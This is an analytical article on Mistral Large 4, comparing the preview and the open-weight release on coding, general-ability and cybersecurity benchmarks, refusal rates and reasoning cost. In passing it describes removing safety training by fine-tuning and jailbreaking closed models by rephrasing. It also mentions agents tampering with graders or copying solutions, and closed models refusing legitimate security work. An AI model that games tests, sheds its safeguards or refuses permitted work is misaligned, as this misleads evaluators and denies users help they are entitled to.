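| What Mistral can do about misuse | Block requests or accounts, replace or withdraw the model | End a partner's access | Publish a safer version and hope that people switch |

Mistral also cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. It noticed the misuse in October because the requests passed through its servers, but it receives no requests from copies that people run on their own hardware.

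The trained refusals also don't stop a determined user. Maier points out that anyone can remove safety training by fine-tuning the model, which here means training it a little further on examples of complying with requests it used to refuse. For a model as large as Large 4, this takes serious hardware, but far less computing than training one from scratch.

The reduced-moderation version was the right one to test before an open release, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards that are active in the public API. Giving partners a model with fewer restrictions comes closer to those conditions, but it doesn't account for an attacker who also trains the model to be better at attacks.

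Companies with closed models can keep access narrow for as long as they like and widen it gradually. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos, a model that could find a great many security flaws, to a few chosen companies, and OpenAI followed with a limited release of its own security model. Mistral's restricted phase could last only a few weeks because it had promised open weights by the end of the month.

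### Mistral's case and the limits of the trial

Mistral argues that too much restriction also causes harm. It says that a provider's refusals can block legitimate vulnerability research, that losing access to a model during an incident is itself a security risk, and that attackers find ways around the safeguards of closed models anyway. In *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, Lample told Ortiz (2026) that open weights let companies build their defences without fearing that the model will suddenly disappear.

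Nolan describes a supporting case from July 2026, when OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

The case shows that defenders benefit from a capable model that will do the work. Early access gives some of them a head start, but three weeks is short. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, about four times the gap between the preview and the open release.

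Mistral also chose both the partners and which of their comments to publish. A company that found the model disappointing would be unlikely to appear on the release page, so readers can learn little about the typical partner's experience from the favourable comments there.

The preview and the final release were 23 days apart, and Mistral reports three weeks of additional training between them. Taken literally, those figures leave about two days to test the finished model. The real margin may have been larger, because the preview checkpoint could have been a few days old when it went public, and Mistral may have given partners newer checkpoints along the way. Still, most of the testing must have been done on earlier versions than the one people downloaded. This matters most for the risk of misuse, because the added training was meant to make the model better at security work.

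## Coding and general ability before and after

The best evidence of what the extra training achieved is Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the preview succeeded in 28.3% of its attempts and the final release in 41%. Two other scores are hard to compare before and after because the tests behind them changed in October. Large 4's combined coding score slipped from 49.8% to 48%, and its general ability score appears to have dropped from 38 to 26.

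### What Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks of a model

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete tasks on a computer by typing commands. The Laude Institute, Stanford University and open-source contributors developed it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on an earlier version, explains that each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests.

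Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, many of them far from ordinary programming. Judging by their names, they include repairing a payments pipeline, designing an impeller in FreeCAD and transcribing four-part choral singing from a recording. The agent may have to submit a compiled program, a formal proof, a musical score or a database snapshot.

The agent can use the internet, but its instructions forbid it to look for solutions to the task. It has up to eight hours. The grading software then copies the agent's files to a separate container and runs the tests there, which makes it harder for the agent to tamper with the tests. There is no partial credit.

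These tasks are hard even for the best models. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 but 33.8% on version 3.0. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight of version 3.0's 74 tasks, repaired 19 others and gave every task the same generous time limit. Agents now rarely run out of time, so scores depend less on how fast they work.

Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, averages the three results, and then averages across tasks. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the record of every successful attempt and changes the result to zero if the agent copied a solution or interfered with the grading. This check matters because the solutions to these tasks are public.

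### Is a 13-point gain more than luck?

A full run has 198 attempts, three at each of 66 tasks. The preview's score of 28.3% means 56 successes, and the final release's 41% means 81 or 82, about 25 more.

Even an unchanged model would get a slightly different score if it took the test again. The standard error estimates how large this variation is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeed and n is the number of attempts. For the preview, p is 0.283 and n is 198, so the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. For the final release, the standard error is 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.5²), or 4.7 points.

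Luck alone produces a difference of more than about two standard errors, which is about 9 points for two scores in this range, only once in 20 times. Large 4's gain is well above 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. A one-point lead over a rival could easily be due to luck.

The formula assumes that all 198 attempts are independent, but three attempts at the same task are not. A model that always solved 27 of the tasks and never solved the other 39 would score 40.9% every time, yet the formula would still give a standard error of 3.5 points. For these 66 tasks alone, the calculation therefore overstates the role of luck, and Large 4 almost certainly got better at them.

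It is harder to tell how much Large 4 improved at terminal work in general, because 66 tasks are a small sample. In the worst case, the three attempts at each task always agree, and the effective sample size is 66.

| What counts as independent | Standard error, preview | Standard error, final release | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 attempts | 3.2 points | 3.5 points | 4.7 points | about 9 points |
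| 66 tasks | 5.5 points | 6.1 points | 8.2 points | about 16 points |

The lower row, which would make a 13-point gain inconclusive, is too strict because both versions attempted the same tasks. An unusually hard task lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between them. Calculating the uncertainty properly requires the results for each task, which Mistral's announcements do not include. The improvement in terminal work is most likely real, but it could easily have been 8 or 18 points on a different set of tasks.

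Some of the gain may come from shorter output rather than better problem-solving. The Terminal-Bench team reports that most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals and cases where a model exceeds its output token limit. The final release writes less than the preview, so it may hit that limit less often. This is still an improvement for users, because the work gets finished.

### Who tested the preview

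On 6 October, Mistral credited the preview's Terminal-Bench score and two other coding scores to private runs by Artificial Analysis, but in its release chart of 29 October, it labelled the same Terminal-Bench score "selfreported".

The two descriptions are compatible. Mistral explained in October that Artificial Analysis had tested the model before the harness was public, and that the results would be added to the Coding Agent Index once the harness was public. The other bars in the release chart are labeled with the index's name, so Mistral probably used "selfreported" to mark the one score that only it had announced. The score also stayed the same, and a new run by Mistral would probably have produced a slightly different one. Most likely, Artificial Analysis measured both versions and Mistral published the first result.

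The agent software, or harness, is a bigger concern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and harness because the harness can affect scores. Mistral's footnote did not name the unreleased harness, so outsiders cannot check whether Artificial Analysis used the same version for the final release. If the harness improved during October, some of the 13 points came from it rather than from the model.

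A change in test conditions could account for part of Large 4's gain. Tian and colleagues saw one unchanged model's score move by nearly five points when the test conditions changed. If an effect of that size raised Large 4's score, the real gain would be about eight points, which might be due to chance. There is no sign that this happened, but the possibility is the weakest point in the comparison.

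### Why the Coding Agent Index went down

The Coding Agent Index combines three tests of different kinds of software work. When Mistral opened the preview, these were Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA.

DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 programming problems in five languages. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, it uses private code, which a model is less likely to have seen in training, and gives the agent only a brief prompt. The preview scored 61.7%.

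SWE-Atlas-QnA, from Scale AI, tests whether an agent understands a program that someone else wrote. The agent has to trace how the code behaves and explain it, without changing any files. A language model checks the answer to each of the 124 questions against a list of criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The preview scored 59.4%.

The preview's index score is the plain average of its three results:

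(61.7 + 59.4 + 28.3) / 3 = 49.8

If only the Terminal-Bench score had changed, the final release would have reached 54%:

(61.7 + 59.4 + 41) / 3 = 54.0

Instead it scored 48%. On its own, this looks as if three weeks of training made Large 4 worse at most coding work.

This is because Artificial Analysis replaced version 1.5 of the index with version 2.0 in October, according to the index's version history. The new version drops DeepSWE, adds a test called FrontierCode v1.1, grades SWE-Atlas-QnA differently, and leaves only Terminal-Bench unchanged.

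| Kind of work | Version 1.5 | Preview | Version 2.0 | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing code | DeepSWE v1.1 | 61.7% | FrontierCode v1.1 | Not in Mistral's charts |
| Working in a terminal | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 28.3% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41% |
| Explaining code | SWE-Atlas-QnA | 59.4% | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | Not in Mistral's charts |
| Average | | 49.8% | | 48% |

The 48% is probably a score on version 2.0 of the coding index rather than version 1.5, though the version history gives only the month of the change. Artificial Analysis used FrontierCode 2.0 when it updated its separate Intelligence Index on 27 October, and it is unlikely to have added the older FrontierCode v1.1 to its coding index after that. Version 2.0 of the coding index was therefore probably already in place when Mistral published the weights on 29 October.

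The alternative is also hard to believe, because it would mean that Large 4's scores on the old DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA tests fell by a combined 18 points during three weeks of further training on coding.

The new tests are enough to account for the drop, though a change of harness could also have had some effect. The weighting of the tests does not explain it. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, a German edition of the methodology from before the change, weights the three tests in version 1.5 equally, and the current version does the same.

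How much each new test contributed is unclear. The three scores average 48% and Terminal-Bench's is 41%, so the other two must average about 51.5%. The corresponding tests in version 1.5 averaged 60.6%.

FrontierCode probably accounts for much of this. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, makes the benchmark, and version 1.1 has 100 tasks from real open-source projects. Each change is graded on whether the project's maintainers would accept it, which is a stricter standard than passing tests. Cognition says in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers chose the tasks by hand and that the benchmark misgrades far fewer attempts than other leading benchmarks do.

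If Large 4's SWE-Atlas-QnA score stayed at 59.4%, its score on FrontierCode v1.1 must have been about 44%. That is more than double the 19.7% it scored on FrontierCode 2.0, a newer set of 132 tasks. Either FrontierCode 2.0 is much harder than v1.1, or the new grading of SWE-Atlas-QnA raised Large 4's score on that benchmark.

Slightly stricter or more lenient grading could move a model's SWE-Atlas-QnA score by several points, because one missed criterion fails the whole answer. The benchmark has 1,306 criteria, or about 10.5 per question. If a model met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 58% of the questions, close to the preview's actual score. At 94%, it would pass about 52%. For version 2.0, Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the criteria, roughly one per question, and replaced the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-6 Luna, which votes five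 times on each criterion.

Artificial Analysis advises comparing index scores only within one set of tests, so the scores of 49.8% and 48% can't show whether Large 4 improved. Mistral had good reason to single out Terminal-Bench in its before-and-after comparison, since it was the only one of the three tests that Artificial Analysis had not changed. But this also means that nobody outside the company can tell whether Large 4 got better at DeepSWE's programming problems or at explaining code. Mistral did not publish a FrontierCode score for the preview either.

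Human ratings can't show how much Large 4 improved, because the evaluation method and the competing models both changed between versions. Mistral commissioned a blind comparison of coding work for each version from Surge AI, which supplies human evaluators. Professional annotators gave the preview an average of 3.74 out of 5, which put it second of five models, behind Claude Opus 5. For the final release, graders chose between pairs of answers, and Large 4 came second again, behind Claude Opus 5.5.

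### General ability on the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis measures broader ability with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests in several fields. On 9 October, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that the preview scored 38 on version 4.3 of the index. Less than three weeks later, the same preview scored 25.

Mistral Large 4's score fell from 38 to 25 because Artificial Analysis published version 5 of the index on 27 October and recalculated the old scores, not because the model had become worse. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

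| Version of the index | Preview | Final release, high reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 38 | No score |
| 5.0 | 25 | No score |
| 5.0.1 | 25 | 26 |
| 5.0.2 | 25 | 26 |

One change was to how much each subject counts. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3, agent tasks and general questions counted for 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning for 20% each. Version 5 has nine tests in four categories that count for 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out the weights.

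Version 5 also gives more weight to tests with private tasks or answers, which make up 60% of the score, up from 45%. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but private tests make this much harder. The large losses among open models would be consistent with such training, but also with the simpler explanation that the new tests are harder and weaker models lose more points on them. Large 4 lost 13 points, about the same as the other open models, so its drop is no reason to suspect it in particular.

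The fair comparison is therefore between the scores of 25 and 26. *Mistral*, Artificial Analysis' page on Mistral's models, lists both versions of Large 4 on index version 5.0.1. The scores stayed the same on version 5.0.2, for which Artificial Analysis switched to Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but corrected graders.

### How narrow the improvement was

The index's one-point gain is much smaller than the 13-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 partly because that benchmark counts for 10% of version 5.0.1 of the index. If Large 4 gained 12.7 points on the benchmark, this alone would raise the index by about 1.3 points, slightly more than the observed increase.

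Outside Terminal-Bench, Large 4's general ability hardly changed. Artificial Analysis rounds the scores, so the true increase in the index could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost two points. Subtracting Terminal-Bench's 1.3 points leaves an average change of between −1.4 and +0.8 points on the other eight tests, which make up the remaining 90% of the index.

The result is more surprising for tests that resemble Terminal-Bench. FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that agents also carry out in a terminal, each make up 15% of the index. If Large 4 had gained 12.7 points on these two as well, the index would have risen by about five points, but it rose by about one. Either the new skill helped only a little with closely related work, or Large 4 improved there and got worse in other subjects.

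This calculation is uncertain because the two indexes test models differently. Since version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis has run its Terminal-Bench tests with a deliberately simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. For the Coding Agent Index, it tests particular combinations of model and harness. Large 4 may have gained less than 13 points with the simpler harness. If so, its scores on the other tests could have risen a little more, but its gain in terminal work would also depend more on the harness.

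Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10% in the index, and random variation on that test alone adds a standard error of about half a point to the difference between the two index scores. Every other test adds more, so an increase of one point cannot be distinguished from no change.

Such uneven improvement is not unusual. JetBrains' Mellum 2 showed the same pattern, and the Intelligence Index includes tests on which coding practice can hardly help, such as 3,000 factual questions that the model has to answer from memory.

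A flat score may still reflect progress, because the final release used less computing time per task than the preview, which would normally be expected to reduce accuracy somewhat. Companies that use Large 4 for terminal work probably got a clearly better model on 29 October, while those that use it to analyse documents or answer factual questions got about the same quality at a lower cost.

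## Cybersecurity skill and refusals before and after

Mistral credited the extra training with "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity when it published the weights. The Terminal-Bench result supports the claim about coding, but there is very little evidence for the one about security. On CyberGym-E2E, the only test of security skill with a known score for both versions, the preview scored 82% and the final release 79%. The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, rose slightly, from about 95% to 96.6%.

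Large 4 was already strong at cybersecurity in the preview. On 9 October, three days after the preview opened, Downing called a security test the model's best result. There is little public evidence that its cybersecurity skill improved afterwards.

### What the Cyber Index measures

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Cyber Index on 25 September, 11 days before the preview. The index measures how well a model can help an organisation's own security team find and fix software flaws. The model works from the program's source code, and no task requires it to produce a working attack. Version 1 combines three tests.

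| Test | Developer | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench | Collinear AI | Find a flaw in a real open-source program, given a general area of concern, and repair it |
| DeepsecBench | Vercel | Find the flaws in application code that experts have confirmed |
| CyberGym-E2E | Berkeley RDI | Find, reproduce and repair memory errors in C and C++ programs |

CyberGym-E2E matters most here because it is the test with two scores. Programs written in C and C++ manage memory directly, and a mistake can make them read or write outside the area they are supposed to use. This may crash the program or, at worst, give an attacker control of it. The test requires the model to find such a mistake, trigger the crash to prove it is real, and fix it without breaking anything else.

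A high score is hard to get because a model can fail at any of these three steps. If they were equally difficult, a model would need to succeed at each about 92% of the time to complete 79% of the tasks. In practice, agents tend to be better at writing the repair than at finding and reproducing the flaw.

*CyberGym-E2E* describes the original collection of 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects. Artificial Analysis uses 131 of them, each from a different project, so a project with a long record of flaws cannot dominate the result. Since these are known flaws in public software, a model may have seen some of the repairs in pretraining. That would help both versions of Large 4 about equally, so it would inflate their scores more than it would distort the comparison between them. Collinear AI and Vercel supplied their tests privately, which makes such prior exposure much less likely.

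Vercel's *DeepsecBench* is harsher because it combines recall with precision, the share of a model's warnings that are correct, so flooding reviewers with false alarms does not help a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first when Vercel released the benchmark, with a score of 35.58.

Hard tests like this help explain why the final release scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E but only 51% on the whole index. If the three tests count equally, its scores on the other two average about 37%.

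The index also leaves out much security work, including incident response, which Artificial Analysis plans to add. CyberGym-E2E is even narrower. Vals AI, which runs a similar test called CyberBench, says most of that test's tasks involve memory errors and related faults rather than web applications, identity systems, malware or network intrusion. Mistral reported that the preview was useful for analysing malware, ranking flaws by urgency and writing rules that detect attacks, but it based this on internal testing and gave no scores.

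### From 82% to 79%

The drop from 82% to 79% amounts to three or four of the 131 tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points if the tasks are independent, so chance could easily explain the drop. The scores are compatible with a real improvement of up to about 7 points or a real decline of up to about 13. Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the range is probably somewhat narrower.

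These results make a massive improvement seem unlikely, at least on this kind of work. The preview's high score limited the possible gain, but the final release could still have scored 18 points higher.

There is no sign that a change in the test hid an improvement here, as one did for the Coding Agent Index. Version 1 of the Cyber Index was less than two weeks old when Mistral opened the preview, and the only revisions Artificial Analysis is known to have made in October were to its coding and general indexes. LeMagIT does write that "revised" tests from Artificial Analysis support Mistral's security claims, but it doesn't make clear whether the security tests were among those revised. An unannounced change to the harness is also possible.

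A small drop could also have less suspicious causes. The final release writes less while it works, and some flaws may need the longer reasoning. It also refuses slightly more malicious requests, and if some of that caution carried over to legitimate work, three or four extra refusals would explain the whole difference. Without the results for each task, outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right or the drop was just chance.

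### The missing index score

A before-and-after comparison on the full Cyber Index would be more informative, but only the open-weight release's score is available. In the text of its October 6 announcement, Mistral doesn't give the preview's score but says it ranked among the top five models in the world and well ahead of other open models from outside China.

The release announcement gives the final version's 51% and charts it beside six rivals, but leaves out the preview. Mistral did include the preview in its charts for Terminal-Bench and refusals, where the final version had improved. A company would normally show a large gain, so the omission is a mild reason to doubt that there was one.

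These estimates again assume that the three tests count equally. If Large 4's scores on CWE-Bench and DeepsecBench had stayed the same, the preview would have scored 52% on the index, one point more than the final release. For the index to have risen ten points, from 41% to 51%, those two scores would have had to rise by an average of 16.5 points while the CyberGym-E2E score fell.

This could have happened, because Large 4 has far more room to improve on those two tests and reinforcement learning often produces uneven gains. But Mistral has not published the numbers needed to confirm it. The preview had already solved 93% of the 40 security-competition exercises in Cybench, probably 37 of them, so later training had almost no room to raise that score.

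The evidence therefore neither supports nor disproves the claim of massive improvements in defensive security. It fits well with the more modest claim that Large 4 remained very good at finding and repairing memory errors while it improved at terminal work.

### When a refusal counts as a failure

Mistral described the preview's 82% on CyberGym-E2E as the highest score of any model. In the same announcement, it said that some of the best closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, get almost no points because they decline the task.

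The score of a model that sometimes refuses depends on two things:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those tasks

The closed models' near-zero scores are almost no guide to their skill, because a model gets no credit for tasks it doesn't attempt. A model that could complete 95% of the tasks but attempts only 2% of them scores about 2%, while a much weaker model that attempts everything and completes half scores 50%. Maier makes this objection to Mistral's claim, writing that the result is "partly a measure of refusal policy rather than skill alone".

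Artificial Analysis charts safety blocks separately from successes, so readers can see how often a model failed because it or its maker's filter declined the work. This is the right approach, but it cannot show how many of the blocked tasks the model would have solved.

The ranking is fair for a company choosing a model to check its own software. Such a company cannot benefit from skills that a model refuses to use, so Large 4 was a better choice for it than Opus 5.5 as Anthropic offered it. But the ranking is misleading about ability and does not show that Mistral had overtaken Anthropic and OpenAI in security, so Mistral was right to explain the refusals beside the score.

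Rankings among open models can also change sharply with the test. GLM-5.3 scores 29% on CyberGym-E2E in the chart that Stanciuc reproduces from Mistral, far below GLM-5.3 Flash. Yet Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models on a security index from Epoch AI. Refusals may explain part of the difference, or the test and the index may measure different skills.

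Refusals are a much smaller problem when comparing the preview with the final release. The final release completed 79% of the tasks, so it cannot have refused more than 21% of them. The same limit for the preview is 18%. Mistral says that the final release handles the index's defensive tasks "without unnecessary refusals", which is consistent with these limits.

### Should a model do this work?

Mistral argues for a model willing to help with security work because closed models' refusals block legitimate work, while attackers increasingly jailbreak those same models by phrasing requests to get around the safeguards. If both claims are true, refusals can hinder honest users more than criminals, who have more reason to work around them.

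A tool shared by attackers and defenders is also more valuable to defenders because, as Vercel notes, they know their own code. A model that works from source code is most useful to someone who has all of it and the authority to install fixes.

But the argument has gaps. Attackers can read the source code of open-source programs as easily as anyone else, and CyberGym-E2E consists entirely of flaws in such programs. Finding a flaw also protects no one until the people who run the software install a fix. Many of them take months to do so, and an attacker needs only one system that is still exposed.

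Attackers who jailbreak a closed model also have to keep finding phrasings that work, and the company can notice the attempts and close their accounts. A capable model with few restrictions removes that effort for attackers as well as defenders. A closed model's restrictions may still stop some attackers even though others get past them.

In October, Mistral took a middle course by giving vetted security teams among its partners a less restricted model and keeping the limits for everyone else. But vetting takes time and tends to favour large, established firms, while a small company under attack needs help that day.

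The disagreement is about who gains more from each improvement in the model, which the Cyber Index was not designed to measure. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* offers some evidence about attacks from the outside. It gives each model 100 simulated websites and other online services without their source code. To solve one, a model must prove all four stages of a break-in, from the first weakness to the end of the chain. In the results of 25 November, Large 4 solved three, while the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22.

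So Large 4's skill with source code does not transfer well to unfamiliar systems that it can only examine from outside. This is somewhat reassuring, although the all-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for partial successes, and some of the failures may have been refusals. Companies also should not expect the model to be a good penetration tester just because it is good at repairing C programs.

### What the refusal rate measures

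Mistral measured refusals using the security-related requests from three public tests. It reports an average of 96.6% for the final release, the highest among the open models it compared.

| Test | Full contents | Part relevant to security |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests in ten categories | Ten requests about malware and hacking |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests in six categories | No separate category, so Mistral had to select them |
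| AgentHarm | 110 harmful tasks for agents that use tools, or 440 with variations | One of 11 categories covers cybercrime |

AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, while JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT mostly test what it will write. This makes AgentHarm particularly relevant to a model that Mistral sells for agent work, because an agent that writes a warning and then carries out the task has still caused harm. For comparison, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 Fast answered 8% to 10% of AgentHarm's requests, though that figure covers every category of harm, not only cybersecurity.

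Mistral does not say how many requests it used in total, which matters because the improvement is so small. If the two versions had answered separate random sets of requests, each set would need about 1,250 requests to distinguish a rise from 95% to 96.6% from chance. The three tests contain only 523 requests in total, or 853 with AgentHarm's variations, and most are unrelated to computer security.

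Mistral gave both versions the same requests, which removes some of the uncertainty, but the improvement may come from very few answers. If Mistral averaged the refusal rates from the three tests, and used JailbreakBench's ten hacking requests for one of them, refusing one more of those requests would raise that test's rate by ten points and the average by 3.3 points, twice the reported improvement.

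The share of malicious requests that Large 4 did not refuse fell by roughly a third, from about 5% to 3.4%. This would be a worthwhile improvement if it holds for a much larger set of requests.

The safest conclusion is that refusals did not get noticeably worse. Training a model to complete tasks can weaken its refusals, as it did in JetBrains' training run. Whatever Mistral did to prevent this seems to have worked, at least for openly malicious requests.

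### Telling attackers from defenders

A model can refuse attackers and still help defenders because their requests usually differ even when the subject is the same. A developer might share a program's source code and ask for a repair that keeps all its features. Someone else might name a company and ask how to get into its network unnoticed. Both requests concern security flaws, but the second involves a victim and a wish to avoid detection. Developers can train the model on many such pairs, rewarding it for helping with the first kind of request and declining the second.

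The evidence suggests that Large 4 makes this distinction well when the difference is clear. It completes many of the Cyber Index tasks, which look like ordinary maintenance, and declines nearly all the requests in the three refusal tests, most of which have an obviously harmful purpose.

Real requests are often less clear. xAI observes that a model sees only limited context, so it is hard to tell bad intentions from curiosity. An attacker can also claim to be the program's developer. A company that runs a model through an API can at least check who its customers are and look for patterns across their requests, but Mistral cannot do this for downloaded copies.

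A model can get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything, so a fair test must also include harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that does this, pairing harmful requests with harmless ones about the same kind of harm. The score combines the model's refusal rate on the harmful requests with its answer rate on the harmless ones, and gives more weight to refusals. Mistral uses the Cyber Index as evidence of helpfulness, which is a reasonable substitute, but it does not test the model on harmless requests that closely resemble the malicious ones.

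The Safety Index also tests whether refusals hold when a user tries common ways around them. Mistral does not mention such attempts in describing its 96.6% figure, which may therefore apply only to direct requests. Refusals can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. xAI found that adding its refusal policy to the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers from Grok 4 Fast. People who run Large 4 on their own machines write their own system prompt and can leave such a policy out.

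They can also remove the trained refusals by training the weights further, and as Maier notes, none of the refusal figures measures that.

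## Fewer tokens and three reasoning modes

In early December, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of one Intelligence Index task at $2.06 for the final release of Large 4 in high mode, about half the preview's $4.21. Most of the saving probably comes from the model using fewer tokens, but Mistral's price changes in October make this harder to confirm.

### Why long reasoning is expensive

A language model writes one token at a time, and each takes a pass through its active parameters. It can read many tokens in a single pass, so reading is cheaper. Mistral's documentation lists $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for the final release. Reasoning counts as output, even if the answer is one line long.

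This hardly matters for a single question. A 500-token question with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer costs about half a cent. But an agent may take dozens of steps, and before each one it rereads the whole conversation, including what it wrote earlier. Mistral's servers can store, or cache, their calculations for text they have already processed, and Mistral charges only $0.07 per million tokens for this cached input.

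Suppose an agent takes 50 steps. At each step it writes 2,000 tokens and gets back 1,000 tokens of results from its command. If all the earlier text is cached, the final release's prices give the costs in the first row:

| | Writing | Rereading cached text | Reading new results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, 2,000 tokens written at each | 21.0¢ | 25.4¢ | 3.4¢ | 49.8¢ |
| 50 steps, 1,000 tokens written at each | 10.5¢ | 16.8¢ | 3.4¢ | 30.7¢ |
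| 25 steps, 2,000 tokens written at each | 10.5¢ | 6.1¢ | 1.7¢ | 18.3¢ |

Halving the model's output at each step cuts the cost by 38%, but halving the number of steps saves far more because the amount of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Caching saves even more than either change. Without it, the task in the first row would cost $2.78.

### The complaint about the preview

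On the day the preview opened, LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the cost of running the model its biggest flaw. But the price per token was not the problem. *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page from the price tracker ModelIndex, listed Large 4 at $0.68 for input and $2.09 for output on 7 October. Mistral Medium 3.5, an older and weaker model, cost more, at $1.50 and $7.50.

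Yet Medium 3.5 costs $1.04 per Intelligence Index task, about a quarter of the preview's $4.21, so the preview must have used several times as many tokens. The comparison is a little unfair to the preview, since Medium 3.5 scores only 5 on the index and may stop early on hard tasks.

Mistral had already promoted short outputs as a selling point when it announced Mistral Small 4. It said the model needed 1,600 characters on a test of long documents, while Qwen models needed about 6,000 for comparable accuracy. It listed lower cost and shorter waits among the benefits.

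### How reinforcement learning can shorten reasoning

Developers have several ways to do this. The most direct is a length penalty, which subtracts a little from the reward for every token the model writes:

reward = result − penalty per token × number of tokens

The penalty's effect depends on how the rest of the group did. If 16 attempts all succeed, eight using 10,000 tokens and eight using 20,000, a penalty of 0.01 per 10,000 tokens gives rewards of 0.99 and 0.98. These differ by only 0.01, but GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation, which here is 0.005. The short attempts therefore get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, as if half the group had succeeded and half had failed.

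So even a tiny penalty pushes the model strongly towards brevity on tasks it has mastered, and lets it learn from groups that would otherwise be useless. On tasks where some attempts fail, the difference between success and failure far outweighs the penalty. This is roughly what a developer would want. But when all 16 attempts fail, the shortest failure gets the highest reward, and the model learns to give up quickly. Penalising only the successful attempts avoids this.

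A token budget is cruder because the software stops each attempt at a fixed length, and unfinished work gets no reward. If a task needs 60,000 tokens and the budget is 50,000, no attempt can succeed and the model learns nothing about solving it. Some limit is unavoidable, though, because long attempts fill the GPUs' memory. NVIDIA capped each attempt at 196,608 total tokens when training on software engineering tasks, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*.

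Developers can also reward an agent for finishing sooner. If each step multiplies the final reward by 0.99, a success is worth 0.78 after 25 steps and 0.61 after 50. This discourages unnecessary commands rather than long text, and those commands often use more resources.

NVIDIA used a grader model that it had trained with a reasoning penalty to save tokens, and it optimised its software engineering training for fewer tokens and more efficient tool calls. It reports that this training improved both accuracy and efficiency on PinchBench, a test that was not part of the training.

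However, some reasoning that looks wasteful is a check that usually finds nothing, such as running the tests again or trying an odd input. A model that skips the check and still passes gets a higher reward than one that runs it. This happens often when the tests are weak, and users then find the mistakes only in real use.

Mistral wrote of "substantial gains in reasoning efficiency" without explaining how it achieved them, and it has not confirmed using any of these methods. It may not have rewarded brevity at all, because a model that gets better at a task also makes fewer mistakes along the way and finishes sooner. But a large drop in token use within three weeks would be easier to explain if Mistral had aimed for it.

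### Low, medium and high

Mistral recommends low mode for simple tasks, medium for everyday ones, and high for the hardest. High mode is the default, so developers who don't choose a mode pay for the most thorough reasoning.

Losing the preview's "none" mode may be a step back for people who use the model to sort emails or pull dates out of invoices, because even a little reasoning adds tokens to tasks that don't need it. Mistral gives no figures for low mode's token use, and Artificial Analysis lists results only for medium and high.

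| | Preview | Final release, medium | Final release, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 25 | 23 | 26 |
| Cost per task | $4.21 | $1.41 | $2.06 |
| Time per task, late November | 39.6 minutes | 14.8 minutes | 20.0 minutes |
| Time per task, early December | 24.9 minutes | 11.3 minutes | 15.0 minutes |

Medium mode scores three points lower than high mode and costs 32% less. It also took 25% to 26% less time per task in both months, which suggests that it generates about a quarter fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis calculates time per task by dividing the number of output tokens by output speed, and both modes should run at about the same speed because they are the same model behind the same API.

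Compared with the preview, medium mode is two points worse and costs a third as much. Many companies would take that trade.

Users can also try medium mode first and repeat failed tasks in high mode. At these average costs, this is cheaper than starting in high mode only if fewer than about 32% of tasks need repeating and the user can recognise a failure. It suits routine work with automatic tests, but on tasks as hard as those in the Intelligence Index, the second attempts would cancel the savings.

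### Four savings with four different yardsticks

| Reported saving | Compared with | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The preview | Output tokens |
| High mode "50% more efficient" | Probably the preview's high mode | Not specified |
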